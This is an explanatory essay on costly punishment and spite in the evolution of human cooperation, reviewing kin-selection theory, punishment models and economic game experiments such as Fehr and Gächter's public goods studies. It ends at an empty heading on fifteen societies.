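# Costly punishment, spite and the evolution of human cooperation

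## What costly punishment and spite are, and how they are measured

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another person's. Biologists, economists, psychologists and anthropologists study it because it may help explain why people cooperate in large groups of non-relatives, even though anyone can do better by enjoying what the others provide and contributing nothing. If some members are willing to punish those who contribute nothing, free-riding stops being profitable and cooperation can last. On this view, a willingness to harm others helped make human societies possible.

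People also pay to harm others who have done nothing wrong, and punishment often starts a quarrel instead of ending one. In their review *Punishment*, Raihani and Bshary (2019) concluded that punishers frequently want to draw level with the target or get ahead, and care less about reforming anyone. Punishment may even have begun as a kind of spite that people only later used to enforce cooperation, a possibility raised in an Undark essay (2018). This leaves open whether paying to harm others helped cooperation to evolve, and whether it matters if the motive was spite.

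### The terms

Researchers define punishment in ways that can settle these questions in advance. Raihani and Bshary start from a classic definition by the zoologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker, under which an act is punishment only if someone has cheated, the victim harms the cheat at a loss to itself, and the cheat then treats the victim better. Punishment therefore promotes cooperation by definition. But Jensen (2010) points out in *Punishment and spite, the dark side of cooperation* that the threat of harm can enforce nearly any behaviour. Much of the harm that people inflict at a loss to themselves also improves nobody's conduct. Raihani and Bshary therefore propose to define punishment only as an act that lowers the immediate payoffs of both actor and recipient. Costly punishment in this sense includes any such act, whether the actor wants the target to behave better or to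 suffer.

*Second-party punishment* is carried out by the person who was harmed, and *third-party punishment* by someone who was not. Punishment is *altruistic* when its benefits go to others and not to the punisher. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, define altruism as costly acts that confer economic benefits on other people. This definition depends on an act's effects, not its motive, so someone who punishes in a rage can still be altruistic. They call the disposition behind such acts *strong reciprocity*, a readiness to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors even when no later gain will follow. A person who cooperates but leaves the cost of punishing to others is a *second-order free rider*.

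*Antisocial punishment* falls on people who contributed as much as the punisher or more. *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) studied this pattern in 16 participant pools around the world. *Competitive punishment* improves the punisher's position relative to the target. These categories overlap, so a single act can be second-party, altruistic and competitive at once.

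Spite has two senses that are easily confused. *Evolutionary spite* is behaviour that lowers the lifetime fitness (roughly, success in leaving descendants) of both actor and recipient. Selection can favour it only under a special condition of relatedness, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1970, and Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, call examples of it extraordinarily rare. *Psychological spite* is wanting another to be worse off for its own sake, whatever the effect on fitness. Behaviour driven by psychological spite is not evolutionary spite if it raises the actor's lifetime fitness, for instance because rivals learn to keep away.

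Researchers do not always keep the terms "punishment" and "spite" separate. Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2010), in *The ‘spiteful’ origins of human cooperation*, call second-party punishment "spiteful" and third-party punishment "altruistic". By that usage, a person who hits back at a cheat has acted spitefully, regardless of what she felt or how it affected her fitness. Watson and colleagues instead distinguish punishment from spite by whether the harm is meant to change the target's behaviour or is an end in itself. That distinction is sensible, but it makes the classification of an act depend on its motive, which nobody can observe directly.

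### Motive and evolutionary function

*Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* (Pfattheicher and Keller, 2014) illustrates the problem of cooperation with litter in a public park. Each visitor avoids a nuisance by leaving their rubbish behind, but if everyone does so, the park is ruined. A woman who has packed up her own picnic might see a man walk away from his and tell him off. She faces an unpleasant few minutes and the risk that he shouts back. If asked about her motives, she might say that he made her angry, that she wants a clean park, or that she could not stand to see him get away with leaving his rubbish when she had cleared up hers.

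Why selection favoured people disposed to punish is a separate question, and Raihani and Bshary set out several possible answers. Targets or onlookers may have behaved better towards punishers afterwards. Where people competed mainly with their neighbours, a punisher may have gained simply by weakening the target. Groups that contained punishers may also have outcompeted groups without them. Another possibility is that the disposition benefited people who met repeatedly, and still leads people to punish in laboratory experiments, where strangers meet once and punishing brings no benefit.

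None of these histories determines what the woman in the park is thinking. She may be angry without thinking about the man's future conduct, even if selection favoured such anger because it changed the conduct of men like him. A sincere wish to reform litterers could also rest on a disposition that spread because it put rivals at a disadvantage. We therefore cannot reject the view that punishment evolved to support cooperation on evidence that punishers enjoy hurting people, or accept it on evidence that they mean well.

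Identifying the motive also takes some inference. Watson and colleagues contrast two animal experiments. In one, chimpanzees were most likely to remove a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them. In the other, capuchin monkeys removed it when the partner had more, regardless of how the partner got it. Watson and colleagues interpret the chimpanzees as punishing and the capuchins as spiteful. The interpretation of the capuchins is a little hasty, since an animal that merely dislikes having less would do the same without any interest in its partner's suffering.

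### The games

Most of the evidence on humans comes from games played for real money, in which anonymous players know the rules and the researcher can count what each player gives up.

In the *dictator game*, the simplest, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. Nobody can punish, so the game measures giving. In the *ultimatum game*, one player (the proposer) offers a division and the other (the responder) can refuse it, which leaves both with nothing. Fehr and Fischbacher report that responders are very likely to reject shares below 25% of the money, and that dictators give much less on average than proposers offer. This difference suggests that proposers are generous partly because they fear rejection.

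Rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game is a form of costly punishment. If the proposer offers 2 of 10 coins, a responder who rejects the offer gives up 2 coins so that the proposer loses 8. Fehr and Fischbacher consider this altruistic because the proposer learns to offer more, which benefits someone else. In their experiment, ten proposers met a new responder in each of ten rounds, and those who had just been rejected raised their next offer by 7% of the sum. But rejection also turns an 8–2 split into 0–0, so a responder who cares nothing for fairness but hates having less than the proposer has good reason to reject too. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* therefore warns against basing theories of norm enforcement on rejections in this game.

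The third-party punishment game adds a witness. An allocator has 100 units and may give any of them to a recipient who has none. The witness has 50 units and can spend them to reduce the allocator's income by three units for every unit spent. Fehr and Fischbacher report that 55% of witnesses punished transfers below 50. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* used both the ultimatum game and the third-party game to measure punishment in a study of 1,762 adults from 15 populations. Punishment by the witness seems to be a purer case of norm enforcement because she has not been harmed, but the allocator is still her rival, since he ends up richer than she is whenever he gives less than 50.

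The *public goods game* is a numerical version of the park example. In a common version, used by Pfattheicher and Keller, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of what each put in. If everyone contributes everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each player gets 32 tokens, 12 more than the 20 each would keep if nobody contributed.

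Contributing leaves each player individually worse off. A contribution of 20 grows to 32 but returns only 8 to the contributor, as *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation* explains for the same game. If three players contribute 20 each and the fourth contributes nothing, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and pays 24 to each of the four. The contributors finish with 24, and the free rider, who kept his 20, finishes with 44.

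The players can now see what the others did and punish them. One contributor pays 4 tokens to remove 12 from the free rider. The *fee-to-fine ratio* compares what the punisher pays with what the target loses, and here it is 1:3. The table compares this with the same payment at a ratio of 1:1.

| | Before punishment | After paying 4 at 1:3 | After paying 4 at 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 24 | 20 | 20 |
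| Free rider | 44 | 32 | 40 |
| Gap between them | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Each of the other two contributors | 24 | 24 | 24 |

### What the fee-to-fine ratio hides

The payment at 1:3 fits two explanations equally well. The contributor may want to make free riding unprofitable. The free rider gained 12 tokens by withholding his, making 44 instead of 32, and a fine of 12 cancels that gain exactly. Or the contributor may resent being 20 tokens behind and want to narrow the gap, which shrinks by two for each token spent. Spending ten would leave both players with 14.

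The size of the fine seldom shows whether a punisher wants to deter or to catch up, though 4 tokens might suggest deterrence and 10 catching up. Players choose their punishments at the same time, so they don't know what the other contributors will add, and someone who wants to deter may want a fine well above the gain.

Punishers in these games usually give up one unit of their own payoff to take three from the target, a 1:3 ratio that *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* calls the standard fixed-rate technology. Raihani and Bshary write that this ratio has "the competitive function inbuilt by default", and they know of no biological rationale for it. A dominant individual can harm a subordinate while losing little itself, but in these games every player can do this to every other player.

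At a 1:1 ratio, the punisher and the free rider lose the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 20 tokens however much the punisher spends. A wish to catch up therefore can't explain punishment at this ratio. Deterrence is still possible but becomes expensive, because cancelling the free rider's gain now costs 12 tokens and leaves the punisher with 12 and the free rider with 32. Raihani and Bshary report that antisocial punishment is extremely rare at this ratio relative to punishment of defectors, as one would expect if much antisocial punishment is competitive.

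A lower total of punishment at 1:1 would prove much less, because moving from 1:3 to 1:1 also triples the cost of any given fine. *On the Design of Peer Punishment Experiments* (Casari, 2005) collects evidence that people buy more punishment when it is cheaper. Comparing who gets punished is more informative. A 1:1 ratio also doesn't rule out psychological spite, since a person who simply wants the free rider to be worse off can still pay to punish them.

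The competitive reading also needs an extra assumption, which is that the punisher wants to catch up with the free rider in particular. In the worked game, he gains on the free rider but falls 4 tokens behind the two contributors who did not punish. His position relative to the average of the other three players does not change, because he loses 4 tokens and their average also falls by 4. The assumption is plausible, since the free rider has the most tokens.

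Some experiments do not hold the ratio constant. In Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's 2000 design, each punishment point removed 10% of the target's earnings. Casari calculated that a player's first point, which costs one token, takes 4.4 tokens from a free rider among three contributors, 3.2 from a member of a fully cooperative group, and only 0.8 from a lone contributor among three free riders. If people punish more when punishment is cheaper, they will punish free riders more heavily under these rules, whether their motive is fairness, envy or spite. Casari thinks the variable ratio probably exaggerated the benefits of punishment. He does not think it overturns the finding that contributors punish free riders, because Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment used a constant ratio and its main results stood. Percentage fines are still in use. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation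 as effectively as costly punishment*, from December 2024, took 10% of the target's earnings for each dollar spent.

Another approach is to remove the offence, so that there is nothing to deter, and test whether people will pay to destroy a stranger's earnings. Many experiments have found that they will, but Watson and colleagues object to the designs. In some, participants gave up nothing to do harm. In many, the only choice was to harm or do nothing, so participants who were bored or curious could act only by doing harm. In Watson and colleagues' own experiment, each of 346 online participants could spend up to 10 points, once and anonymously, to raise or lower a partner's score by three points per point spent. The partner was a computer program, and most participants had first read an invented report of what earlier players chose. About 66% raised the score, 25% left it alone and 8.38%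 lowered it. Based on earlier experiments, the researchers had expected 10 to 40% to lower it.

Even 8% may overstate how common intentional harm was. Of the 16 participants who lowered the partner's score and answered a later question about what they had done, only nine described it correctly, so the other seven were either confused or ashamed. And since every point they spent took three from the partner, some of those who understood what they were doing may have wanted only to finish ahead.

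## Early evolutionary models of spite and punishment, 1970–1995

Natural selection should remove any tendency to give up offspring just to reduce a rival's, because animals with that tendency leave fewer descendants than those without it. Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, sorts social behaviour by its effects on the reproduction of the actor and the recipient. Mutualism helps both, and selfishness helps the actor at the recipient's expense. Altruism helps the recipient and spite harms it, but both reduce the actor's own reproduction, so it is hard to see how selection could favour either. Hamilton explained altruism in 1964 by counting its effects on the actor's relatives, and in 1970 he applied the same reasoning to spite.

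### Hamilton's rule for spite

Hamilton's rule is that selection favours a social behaviour when rB > C. C is the number of offspring the actor gives up, B is the number the recipient gains, and r is the genetic relatedness of the recipient to the actor. Full siblings usually have a relatedness of one half, so selection favours giving up one offspring if a sister gains three, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 1. A spiteful act leaves both the actor and the recipient with fewer offspring, so C is positive and B is negative. Spite can therefore evolve only if r is negative too, because otherwise rB would be zero or less.

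Relatedness, r, can be negative if it compares the recipient with the population average. Biologists often read r instead as the probability that two individuals inherited the same gene from a common ancestor, which cannot be negative. Gardner recounts that Hamilton came to accept negative relatedness after discussions with George Price, whose equation for changes in gene frequency he used to restate the rule in terms of the comparison with the average. In this version, r is positive if the recipient is more likely than the average member of the population to carry the actor's genes, and negative if it is less likely. The same two animals can therefore be positively related in one population and negatively related in another. When a negatively related recipient loses offspring, the actor's genes become more common.

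How far r falls below zero depends on the number of competitors. Suppose that N individuals compete only with one another and that the actor can't tell which of the others are closer kin. The actor's average relatedness to the whole population is zero, because the population is the standard of comparison. But the population includes the actor, whose relatedness to itself is 1, so its relatedness to the others must be negative to balance this:

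(1/N) × 1 + ((N − 1)/N) × r = 0, which gives r = −1/(N − 1).

With five competitors, relatedness (r) is −0.25. If the actor gives up 1 offspring to destroy 5 of a rival's, rB is −0.25 × −5, or 1.25. This is more than the 1 offspring given up, so selection favours the harm. With 101 competitors, r is −0.01, and the harm must exceed 100 times the actor's own loss.

We can check this without using relatedness. Suppose each of the five animals would have had 10 offspring without the attack, and all the young compete for a fixed number of places. After the attack, the actor has 9 offspring, the victim has 5 and the other three have 10 each, for a total of 44. The actor's share of the young rises from 20% to 20.5%. Among 101 animals, the same attack would reduce the actor's share from 0.99% to 0.90%.

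The three bystanders do better than the actor, and each now has 22.7% of the young without giving anything up. Spite therefore has its own free-rider problem, because an animal that harms one rival also helps all its other rivals, and its share of the benefit shrinks as the population grows.

Hamilton expected spite to play little part in evolution, because relatedness (r) is far below zero only in tiny populations. In 1971 he called spite the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree".

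### Local competition

Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, accept that spite needs a small population but argue that the relevant population is the individuals who compete with one another, which may be a handful of neighbours in a species of millions. If the young stay near home and compete for a fixed number of places there, a parent succeeds by doing better than its neighbours, but if they scatter widely, it succeeds by having many offspring, and ruining one neighbour makes hardly any difference.

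Gardner and West discuss a formula for this from a model of warfare between bacteria. If k is the proportion of a group made up of the actor and its clones, and a is the proportion of competition that takes place inside the group, then the actor's relatedness to the non-relatives in its group is −ak/(1 − ak). For an actor alone among four non-relatives, k is one fifth, and the case for spite weakens quickly as competition spreads beyond the group.

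| Share of competition inside the group | Relatedness to the other four | Harm needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.25 | more than 4 |
| 50% | −0.11 | more than 9 |
| 10% | −0.02 | more than 49 |
| 0% | 0 | no amount is enough |

The top row may not describe spite at all. The actor in the five-animal example gave up an offspring but ended with a larger share of the places, so it gained overall. Robert Boyd suggested in 1982 that many supposed cases of spite are really selfish for this reason. Gardner and West reply that the negative r already includes the actor's gain from weaker competition, as long as we measure r against the average competitor. Both interpretations predict the same behaviour. But if spite must lower the actor's own lifetime fitness, I think Boyd is right about the five unrelated animals.

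For a clearer case, suppose one of the other four is the actor's clone, and the actor spares it and attacks a non-relative, giving up 1 offspring to destroy 2. The actor's share of the young falls from 20% to 19.1%, but the clone's rises from 20% to 21.3%, so their combined share rises from 40% to 40.4%. The actor's genes spread even though the actor does worse. Patel and colleagues (2020) describe a long-standing argument that spite can't evolve unless actors can direct harm away from kin.

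The same distinction applies to people. Raihani and Bshary count punishment as spite in Hamilton's sense only if it leaves the punisher worse off over a lifetime and the punisher's kin benefit from the target's weakness, which would exclude most competitive punishment.

### Why accepted cases are rare

Most candidate examples of spite come from bacteria and insects. Many bacteria make toxins called bacteriocins, which often kill only members of their own species. An *Escherichia coli* cell may have to die to release its toxin, but its clones carry a gene that protects them, so the victims are non-relatives. In *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on another bacterium. Spiteful strains did better when competition was local than when it was global, and better at intermediate relatedness than at high relatedness.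 Gardner and West had predicted that spite would be most common at intermediate levels of kinship. A bacterium surrounded by its own clones has no non-relatives nearby to poison, and one with very few clones nearby has few relatives that could benefit.

In some parasitic wasps, a male egg and a female egg inside the same host insect each divide into a brood of identical siblings. Some of the larvae, mostly females, develop early, never reproduce and kill siblings of the opposite sex. Food in the host is limited, so this leaves more for the killers' identical siblings.

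Egg-eating among ants, bees and wasps is harder to classify. Workers often eat eggs that other workers have laid, which frees food for the queen's sons. These sons are the workers' brothers and are more closely related to them than other workers' sons are. Some biologists therefore explained egg-eating by its benefit to a third party, a form of spite that E. O. Wilson had proposed in 1975 because he found negative relatedness implausible. Gardner and West point out that the young compete within the colony. Compared with the average competitor, a nephew is negatively related to the worker that eats him, so Hamilton's explanation also applies.

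Watson and colleagues attribute the shortage of known examples of evolutionary spite to two things: it is hard to rule out that an apparently spiteful animal gains something later, and harming outsiders is seldom the best way to help one's relatives. Gardner and West think spite is more widespread than the known examples suggest, partly because biologists have tended to redescribe it as altruism or selfishness. The disagreement is largely about labels, but the bacteria and wasps are convincing examples because an actor that dies or never reproduces can't benefit later.

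Humans are much less likely to provide examples of evolutionary spite. A person who gives something up to harm someone usually survives and may well gain more than they gave up. To establish evolutionary spite, a researcher would have to show that people who harmed others reduced their own lifetime reproduction, and no game played for money can show that.

### How punishment could sustain cooperation

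Hamilton's rule can account for harm that does nothing for cooperation, but the idea that harm might support cooperation among non-relatives grew out of problems with the theory of reciprocity. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers showed that unrelated individuals can gain by helping one another if each helps only those who help in return. Sripada (2005), in *Punishment and the Strategic Structure of Moral Systems*, explains why reciprocity works for pairs but fails in larger groups. Suppose ten people agree that each will cooperate as long as all the others do. If one defects, the other nine can respond only by defecting as well, which hurts them as well as the defector.

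In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) replaced this withdrawal of help with a penalty on the defector alone, which they called retribution. In their model, members of a group interact repeatedly. In each interaction, they first choose whether to give up some of their own payoff to cooperate, and then whether to give some up to penalise particular members. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common over the generations.

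The public goods game illustrates what happens, though the numbers here are not Boyd and Richerson's. Suppose the four players from the earlier example meet round after round, with 20 new tokens each time. At first nobody contributes, so everyone keeps 20. Then one player contributes all her tokens and spends 4 to fine each of the others 12, and they respond by contributing all their tokens from then on. In the round when she fines them, she gets back 8 of her 20 tokens and spends 12 on fines, which leaves her 4 tokens in debt. Everyone earns 32 in each later round. After three rounds, counting the one with the fines, she has 60 tokens, the same as if nobody had contributed, and from the fourth round she is ahead.

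A lone punisher can therefore do better than people in groups that have no punisher, but her three companions do better still. Each of them finished the first round with 16 tokens and has earned the same as she has since then, so she stays 20 tokens behind them. As punishers become more common, more people are in groups where somebody else will punish, and not punishing becomes the better strategy. Henrich and Boyd (2001) state the general result that if the private benefits of punishing exceed its costs, punishers may increase at first but can't get beyond a modest frequency.

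A lone punisher fares worse in a large group. Among 100 players, a contribution of 20 tokens returns only 0.32 to the person who makes it, so a fine must be nearly 20 tokens to cancel the gain from withholding. At a fee-to-fine ratio of 1:3, the punisher would have to spend about 650 tokens to fine the other 99 players. She would need another 56 rounds of full cooperation to recover her losses, and nobody could count on a group staying together that long.

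### Second-order free riders

A group that starts out full of punishers avoids the expense of converting everyone, but its punishers must still pay to fine people who withhold contributions. Some people will do this by mistake or because they are new, even where it never benefits them. A second-order free rider contributes like everyone else, so she isn't fined. Because she doesn't punish, she also keeps the 4 tokens that a punisher spends on each offender.

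Selection therefore favours cooperators who don't punish over those who do. Punishers become fewer until the remaining fines no longer deter anyone, and withholding contributions becomes advantageous again. Henrich and Boyd describe punishment as a public good in its own right, which cooperators can exploit by leaving the punishing to others. Punishment meant to solve the free-rider problem thus creates a second one. The second problem is milder in one respect, because these second-order free riders gain very little by not punishing when offences are rare. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues later built a group-selection model around that difference in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003).

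Boyd and Richerson considered a stricter strategy, called moralistic. A moralist cooperates, punishes those who don't, and punishes those who fail to punish offenders. Suppose a group of four contains one offender, two moralists and one player who contributes but won't punish. She saves 4 tokens by sparing the offender, but each moralist then fines her 12, so she would have done better to punish. If the penalties are large enough, moralists can persist even in large groups, because selfish people have reason both to cooperate and to punish.

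Fining a non-punisher also costs something, so a player could fine non-contributors and let non-punishers off. Henrich and Boyd warn of an infinite regress, with a new penalty for every new kind of shirking. A rule can stop the regress if it requires members to punish anyone who breaks any part of it, including the duty to punish. But members must then know who punished whom and for what, which is plausible in a village where everyone gossips and much less so in a group of several hundred.

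Moralists also have trouble spreading when they are rare. One moralist among 99 people who neither contribute nor punish would have to fine all of them for not contributing and again for not punishing one another. The model therefore explains the persistence of cooperation better than its origin.

### Why the same model can sustain any rule

The moralists' reasoning does not depend on the enforced behaviour being useful. Suppose that, instead of contributing to a pot, each of four players must burn all 20 of their tokens every round. A player who refuses keeps 20 tokens but loses 36 when the other three each fine her 12. A player who burns his own tokens but does not fine her saves 4, then loses 24 when the other two fine him. If everyone obeys, they all end the round with nothing, although each would keep 20 if they all dropped the rule. No one gains by being the first to break it. Moralists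 could also enforce a rule against contributing to the common good.

The words "or anything else" in Boyd and Richerson's title refer to this result, which counts against any simple claim that punishment explains human cooperation. Punishment can explain why people keep to the rules their group enforces, but not why so many of those rules are beneficial. Competition between groups is one candidate explanation, since groups that enforce sharing might outlast those that enforce waste.

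Sripada treats the same result as an advantage. He wants to explain why people obey moral rules in general, including burdensome taboos and rules about rank as well as rules about sharing. Since punishment can stabilise many different rules, it could also help explain why morality varies so much between societies. He has a point about the variety, but an account that fits every possible set of rules equally well can't explain why people so often settled on rules that helped them cooperate.

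### Punishment that pays the punisher back

Clutton-Brock and Parker's 1995 definition suggests a simpler reason for punishment to evolve. The cheat's improved behaviour later more than makes up for the punisher's initial loss. Raihani and Bshary note that this closely resembles Boyd and Richerson's retribution. In both, selection favours the act because the punisher benefits later.

Punishment of this kind benefits the punisher over a lifetime, so it is selfish rather than spiteful in the evolutionary sense. If the cheat also does better once cooperation resumes, it is mutually beneficial instead. The punisher and the cheat have to meet again, and the cheat has to learn from the experience. Neither negative relatedness nor penalties for people who fail to punish are required.

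In the four-player game, a contributor who spends 4 tokens to reform one free rider receives 8 more tokens in every later round, as do the other two contributors, who spent nothing on punishment. Each contributor would rather punish than let the free riding continue, but would most like someone else to do it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, and Raihani and Bshary cite work suggesting that punishment often has this structure. If so, punishing can be in the punisher's own interest. In a group of 100, however, reforming one free rider brings the punisher only 0.32 more tokens a round. Imposing a fine large enough to deter him costs her about 6.6 tokens, which take 21 rounds to recover.

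Biologists have documented punishment in only a few other species. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger reef fish, called clients, but prefer the clients' protective mucus. Clients may punish cleaners to make them keep to eating parasites. Male cleaners also punish their female partners for cheating a client the pair are serving together.

Vervet monkeys punish each other during encounters between groups. Females punish males who don't take part in the fighting, while males punish females who start attacks. Punishment can therefore encourage fighting as well as discourage it.

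Clutton-Brock and Parker's explanation works less well when the punisher and the punished will never meet again. A woman who tells off a litterer gains nothing from his improved manners if he never returns to her park, though she may still gain if onlookers treat her better for it. If he never returns and nobody is watching, she is worse off for telling him off, and any benefit goes to people she may never meet.

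## The experiments that made punishment central, 1986–2006

In experiments between 1986 and 2006, psychologists, economists and anthropologists found that many people pay to punish others in situations like that of the woman in the park. If people cared only about their own income, she would say nothing to a litterer she will never meet again. The experiments made punishment a leading explanation of human cooperation.

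### Paying for sanctions

Toshio Yamagishi found in *The provision of a sanctioning system as a public good* (1986) that people in a public goods game would pay for a system of sanctions, although in theory second-order free riders should have left it unfunded.

In 1992 the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, with James Walker and Roy Gardner, let players in a game about sharing a common resource pay to fine one another. Players chose their targets by reputation. The same people played together throughout, without knowing how many rounds there would be. A player who fined someone could therefore hope to earn the money back if that person behaved better later, as in the self-interested punishment that Clutton-Brock and Parker described. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter set out to remove that possibility.

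### Fehr and Gächter's experiment with strangers

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) describes sessions with 112 students at the University of Zurich. Groups of four played the public goods game with the same endowment and multiplier as in the earlier example. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In some sessions the groups stayed together, while in others a computer shuffled 24 people into new groups of four before every round.

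In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each group member had contributed and could then assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Every point removed 10% of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30. A lone contributor would have had to pay 30 tokens to wipe out the earnings of a free rider who had made 44. Three contributors could do it for a total of 14 tokens by assigning three, three and four points.

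Players never learned who had fined them. In the groups that stayed together, the screen listed the other members in a new order each round, so nobody could build a reputation or hold a grudge against a particular person.

If everyone cares only about money, and knows that everyone else does too, punishment should make no difference in this game. Nobody will pay to fine anyone in the last round, because there is no later round in which to recover the cost. Free riders can foresee this, so they will contribute nothing. Since nothing done in the ninth round can change the tenth, the same reasoning applies to the ninth, and so on back to the first.

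The students behaved quite differently. The table gives their average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the last round without punishment, 75% of the reshuffled players and 53% of those in fixed groups contributed nothing. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the players in fixed groups contributed all 20 tokens. The reshuffled players never settled on a common amount, and no more than 14% of them chose any single one.

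Some sessions began with the punishment rounds and others ended with them. Contributions jumped in the round when punishment became available halfway through, before anyone had been fined, and fell immediately when it was removed. Players evidently expected others to punish free-riding, and many contributed to avoid being fined.

Players also received more information in the rounds with punishment. In the rounds without it, they learned only the group's total contribution, which could have explained part of the difference in contributions. But Fehr and Gächter's 1999 working paper, a longer version of the same study, mentions two further sessions in which players without punishment saw every individual contribution. These players contributed no more than those who saw only the total.

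### What re-matching rules out

In the reshuffled sessions, reforming a free rider would usually benefit people other than the punisher. But with 24 people in the room, the punisher had a 3 in 23 chance, or 13%, of being grouped with the same free rider again in any later round. Someone who fined a free rider in the first round might therefore hope to meet him again at least once in the next nine.

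Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two more sessions, described in the working paper, in which nobody met anyone twice and everyone knew it. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the ordinary reshuffled sessions. People punished low contributors just as heavily, even in the final round, so the hope of getting the money back can't explain why they punished.

Re-matching rules out one self-interested motive for punishment, the expectation of earning more later, but punishing a free rider still immediately narrows the gap in earnings. The design therefore doesn't show whether punishers wanted to enforce a norm or to catch up with the free rider.

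### Whom people punished, and what happened next

Players received more punishment points the further their contribution fell below the average of the other three group members. Each token below that average added about 0.24 points in the reshuffled groups and 0.42 in the fixed ones. Players in fixed groups who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points and lost about two thirds of their earnings for the round. People who contributed more than the average also received some points, but the number did not rise with the size of their contribution.

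Fehr and Gächter counted 368 cases in the reshuffled groups of players fining someone who had held back some tokens, and the target contributed more in the next round in 78% of them. In the fixed groups, the target contributed more after 89% of 125 such fines. The increases averaged about four tokens.

The fines may not be why the people who were fined went on to contribute more. Raihani and Bshary point out that people who contribute less than their companions may raise their contributions simply because the companions contributed more. In later two-player experiments that separated these influences, being fined had no additional effect on whether a defector cooperated in the next round. This is a good objection, but it concerns the effect of individual fines. Fehr and Gächter controlled whether punishment was available, and the same people contributed far more when it was.

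Their explanation for the difference is that many people will cooperate only if others do. If these people can't punish free riders, they respond by contributing less, and cooperation breaks down, whereas punishment lets them fine the free riders and go on contributing. Fehr and Fischbacher concluded more generally that a minority of altruists can force a selfish majority to cooperate, and that under other rules a few egoists can make many altruists defect.

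Fehr and Gächter's better-known experiment, published in 2002 as *Altruistic punishment in humans*, simplified the rules. The ratio of the punisher's fee to the target's fine was now fixed at 1:3, according to the textbook summary in Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*. Players had six rounds with punishment and six without, and never met anyone twice. Contributions rose from round to round with punishment and declined without it. The mathematician Karl Sigmund points out in *Punish or perish?* (2007) that punishers knew any improvement in the target's behaviour would benefit only other people, which is why punishing looked altruistic.

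In the 2000 experiment, only the fixed groups came close to full cooperation, while strangers were contributing about 60% of their tokens by the end. Sigmund also writes that contributions climb quickly to almost 100% even among people who will never meet again, which overstates what the strangers contributed.

### Anger

Fehr and Gächter thought people punish out of anger rather than for money. Their working paper opens with the petrol queues of the 1979 oil crisis, where American drivers fought with people who pushed in and one man was shot dead. The drivers were unlikely to queue with the same people again.

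To test the idea, they asked 33 people who had not played the game to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed only 2 francs. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents' anger and annoyance averaged 5.7 when the others had contributed 14, 16 and 18 francs, and 3.8 when the others had contributed 3, 5 and 7. Respondents also imagined being the free rider and rated how angry the rest of the group would be. Those ratings averaged 6.3 and 4.2, slightly higher than the anger respondents reported feeling themselves.

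Free riders who expect others to be angry have a reason to contribute before anyone fines them. A threat to punish at a loss is hard to believe from a calculating person, because she will be better off letting the matter drop when the time comes, but an angry person may carry it out anyway. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank had both argued in the 1980s that emotions make threats credible in this way.

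The questionnaire is weak evidence that anger causes punishment, because it recorded what people thought they would feel in an imaginary situation, and none of them had punished anybody. It does show that anger at free-riding, like the fines, rises with the gap between the free rider and everyone else.

### Witnesses who had lost nothing

In *Third party punishment and social norms* (2004), Fehr and Fischbacher tested whether people also enforce norms when they have not been harmed.

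In the version with an allocator, a recipient and a witness, 66 people played once each. Before learning what the allocator had done, the witnesses stated how much they would spend on punishment for each amount he might give. Most of them punished allocators who gave less than half. An allocator who gave nothing lost 42 of his 100 units on average. But he lost only 8.4 units for every 10 he held back, so he still ended up with slightly more by giving less.

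Envy of the richer allocator could explain these fines, but it is a less likely explanation in a second game. Two players each had 10 points and could keep them or send them to the other, in which case the experimenter tripled them. A witness with 40 points then decided whether to fine either player. A player who kept his points while his partner sent hers also had 40 points, so he was no richer than the witness, yet 11 of the 24 witnesses fined him.

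When both players kept their points, each ended with 25, including a bonus that both received in every case. This left them well behind the witness, but five of the 24 witnesses still fined them. When both sent their points, each ended with 45, which put them ahead of the witness, and only one witness paid to fine them. A witness who wanted to catch up would have fined the players who sent their points, not those who kept them. Very few witnesses imposed these fines, and the fines for joint selfishness were small, but this is the best evidence in these experiments that some people punish the breach of a norm regardless of how it affects their relative position.

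Fehr and Fischbacher also compared punishment by witnesses with punishment by victims. In the same exchange game, victims spent an average of 8.4 points to fine a partner who had kept his points, which cost the partner 25. Witnesses who saw someone exploit a cooperative partner spent an average of 3.1, which cost the offender 9. Keeping the points gained the offender 10, so only punishment by the victim made it unprofitable.

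They concluded that enforcing a norm takes more than one witness, and thought real offenders would often face several. That may be so, but each witness would then have a reason to leave the punishing to the others. The experiment couldn't test whether witnesses would do this, because each offender faced only one possible punisher.

### Fifteen societies

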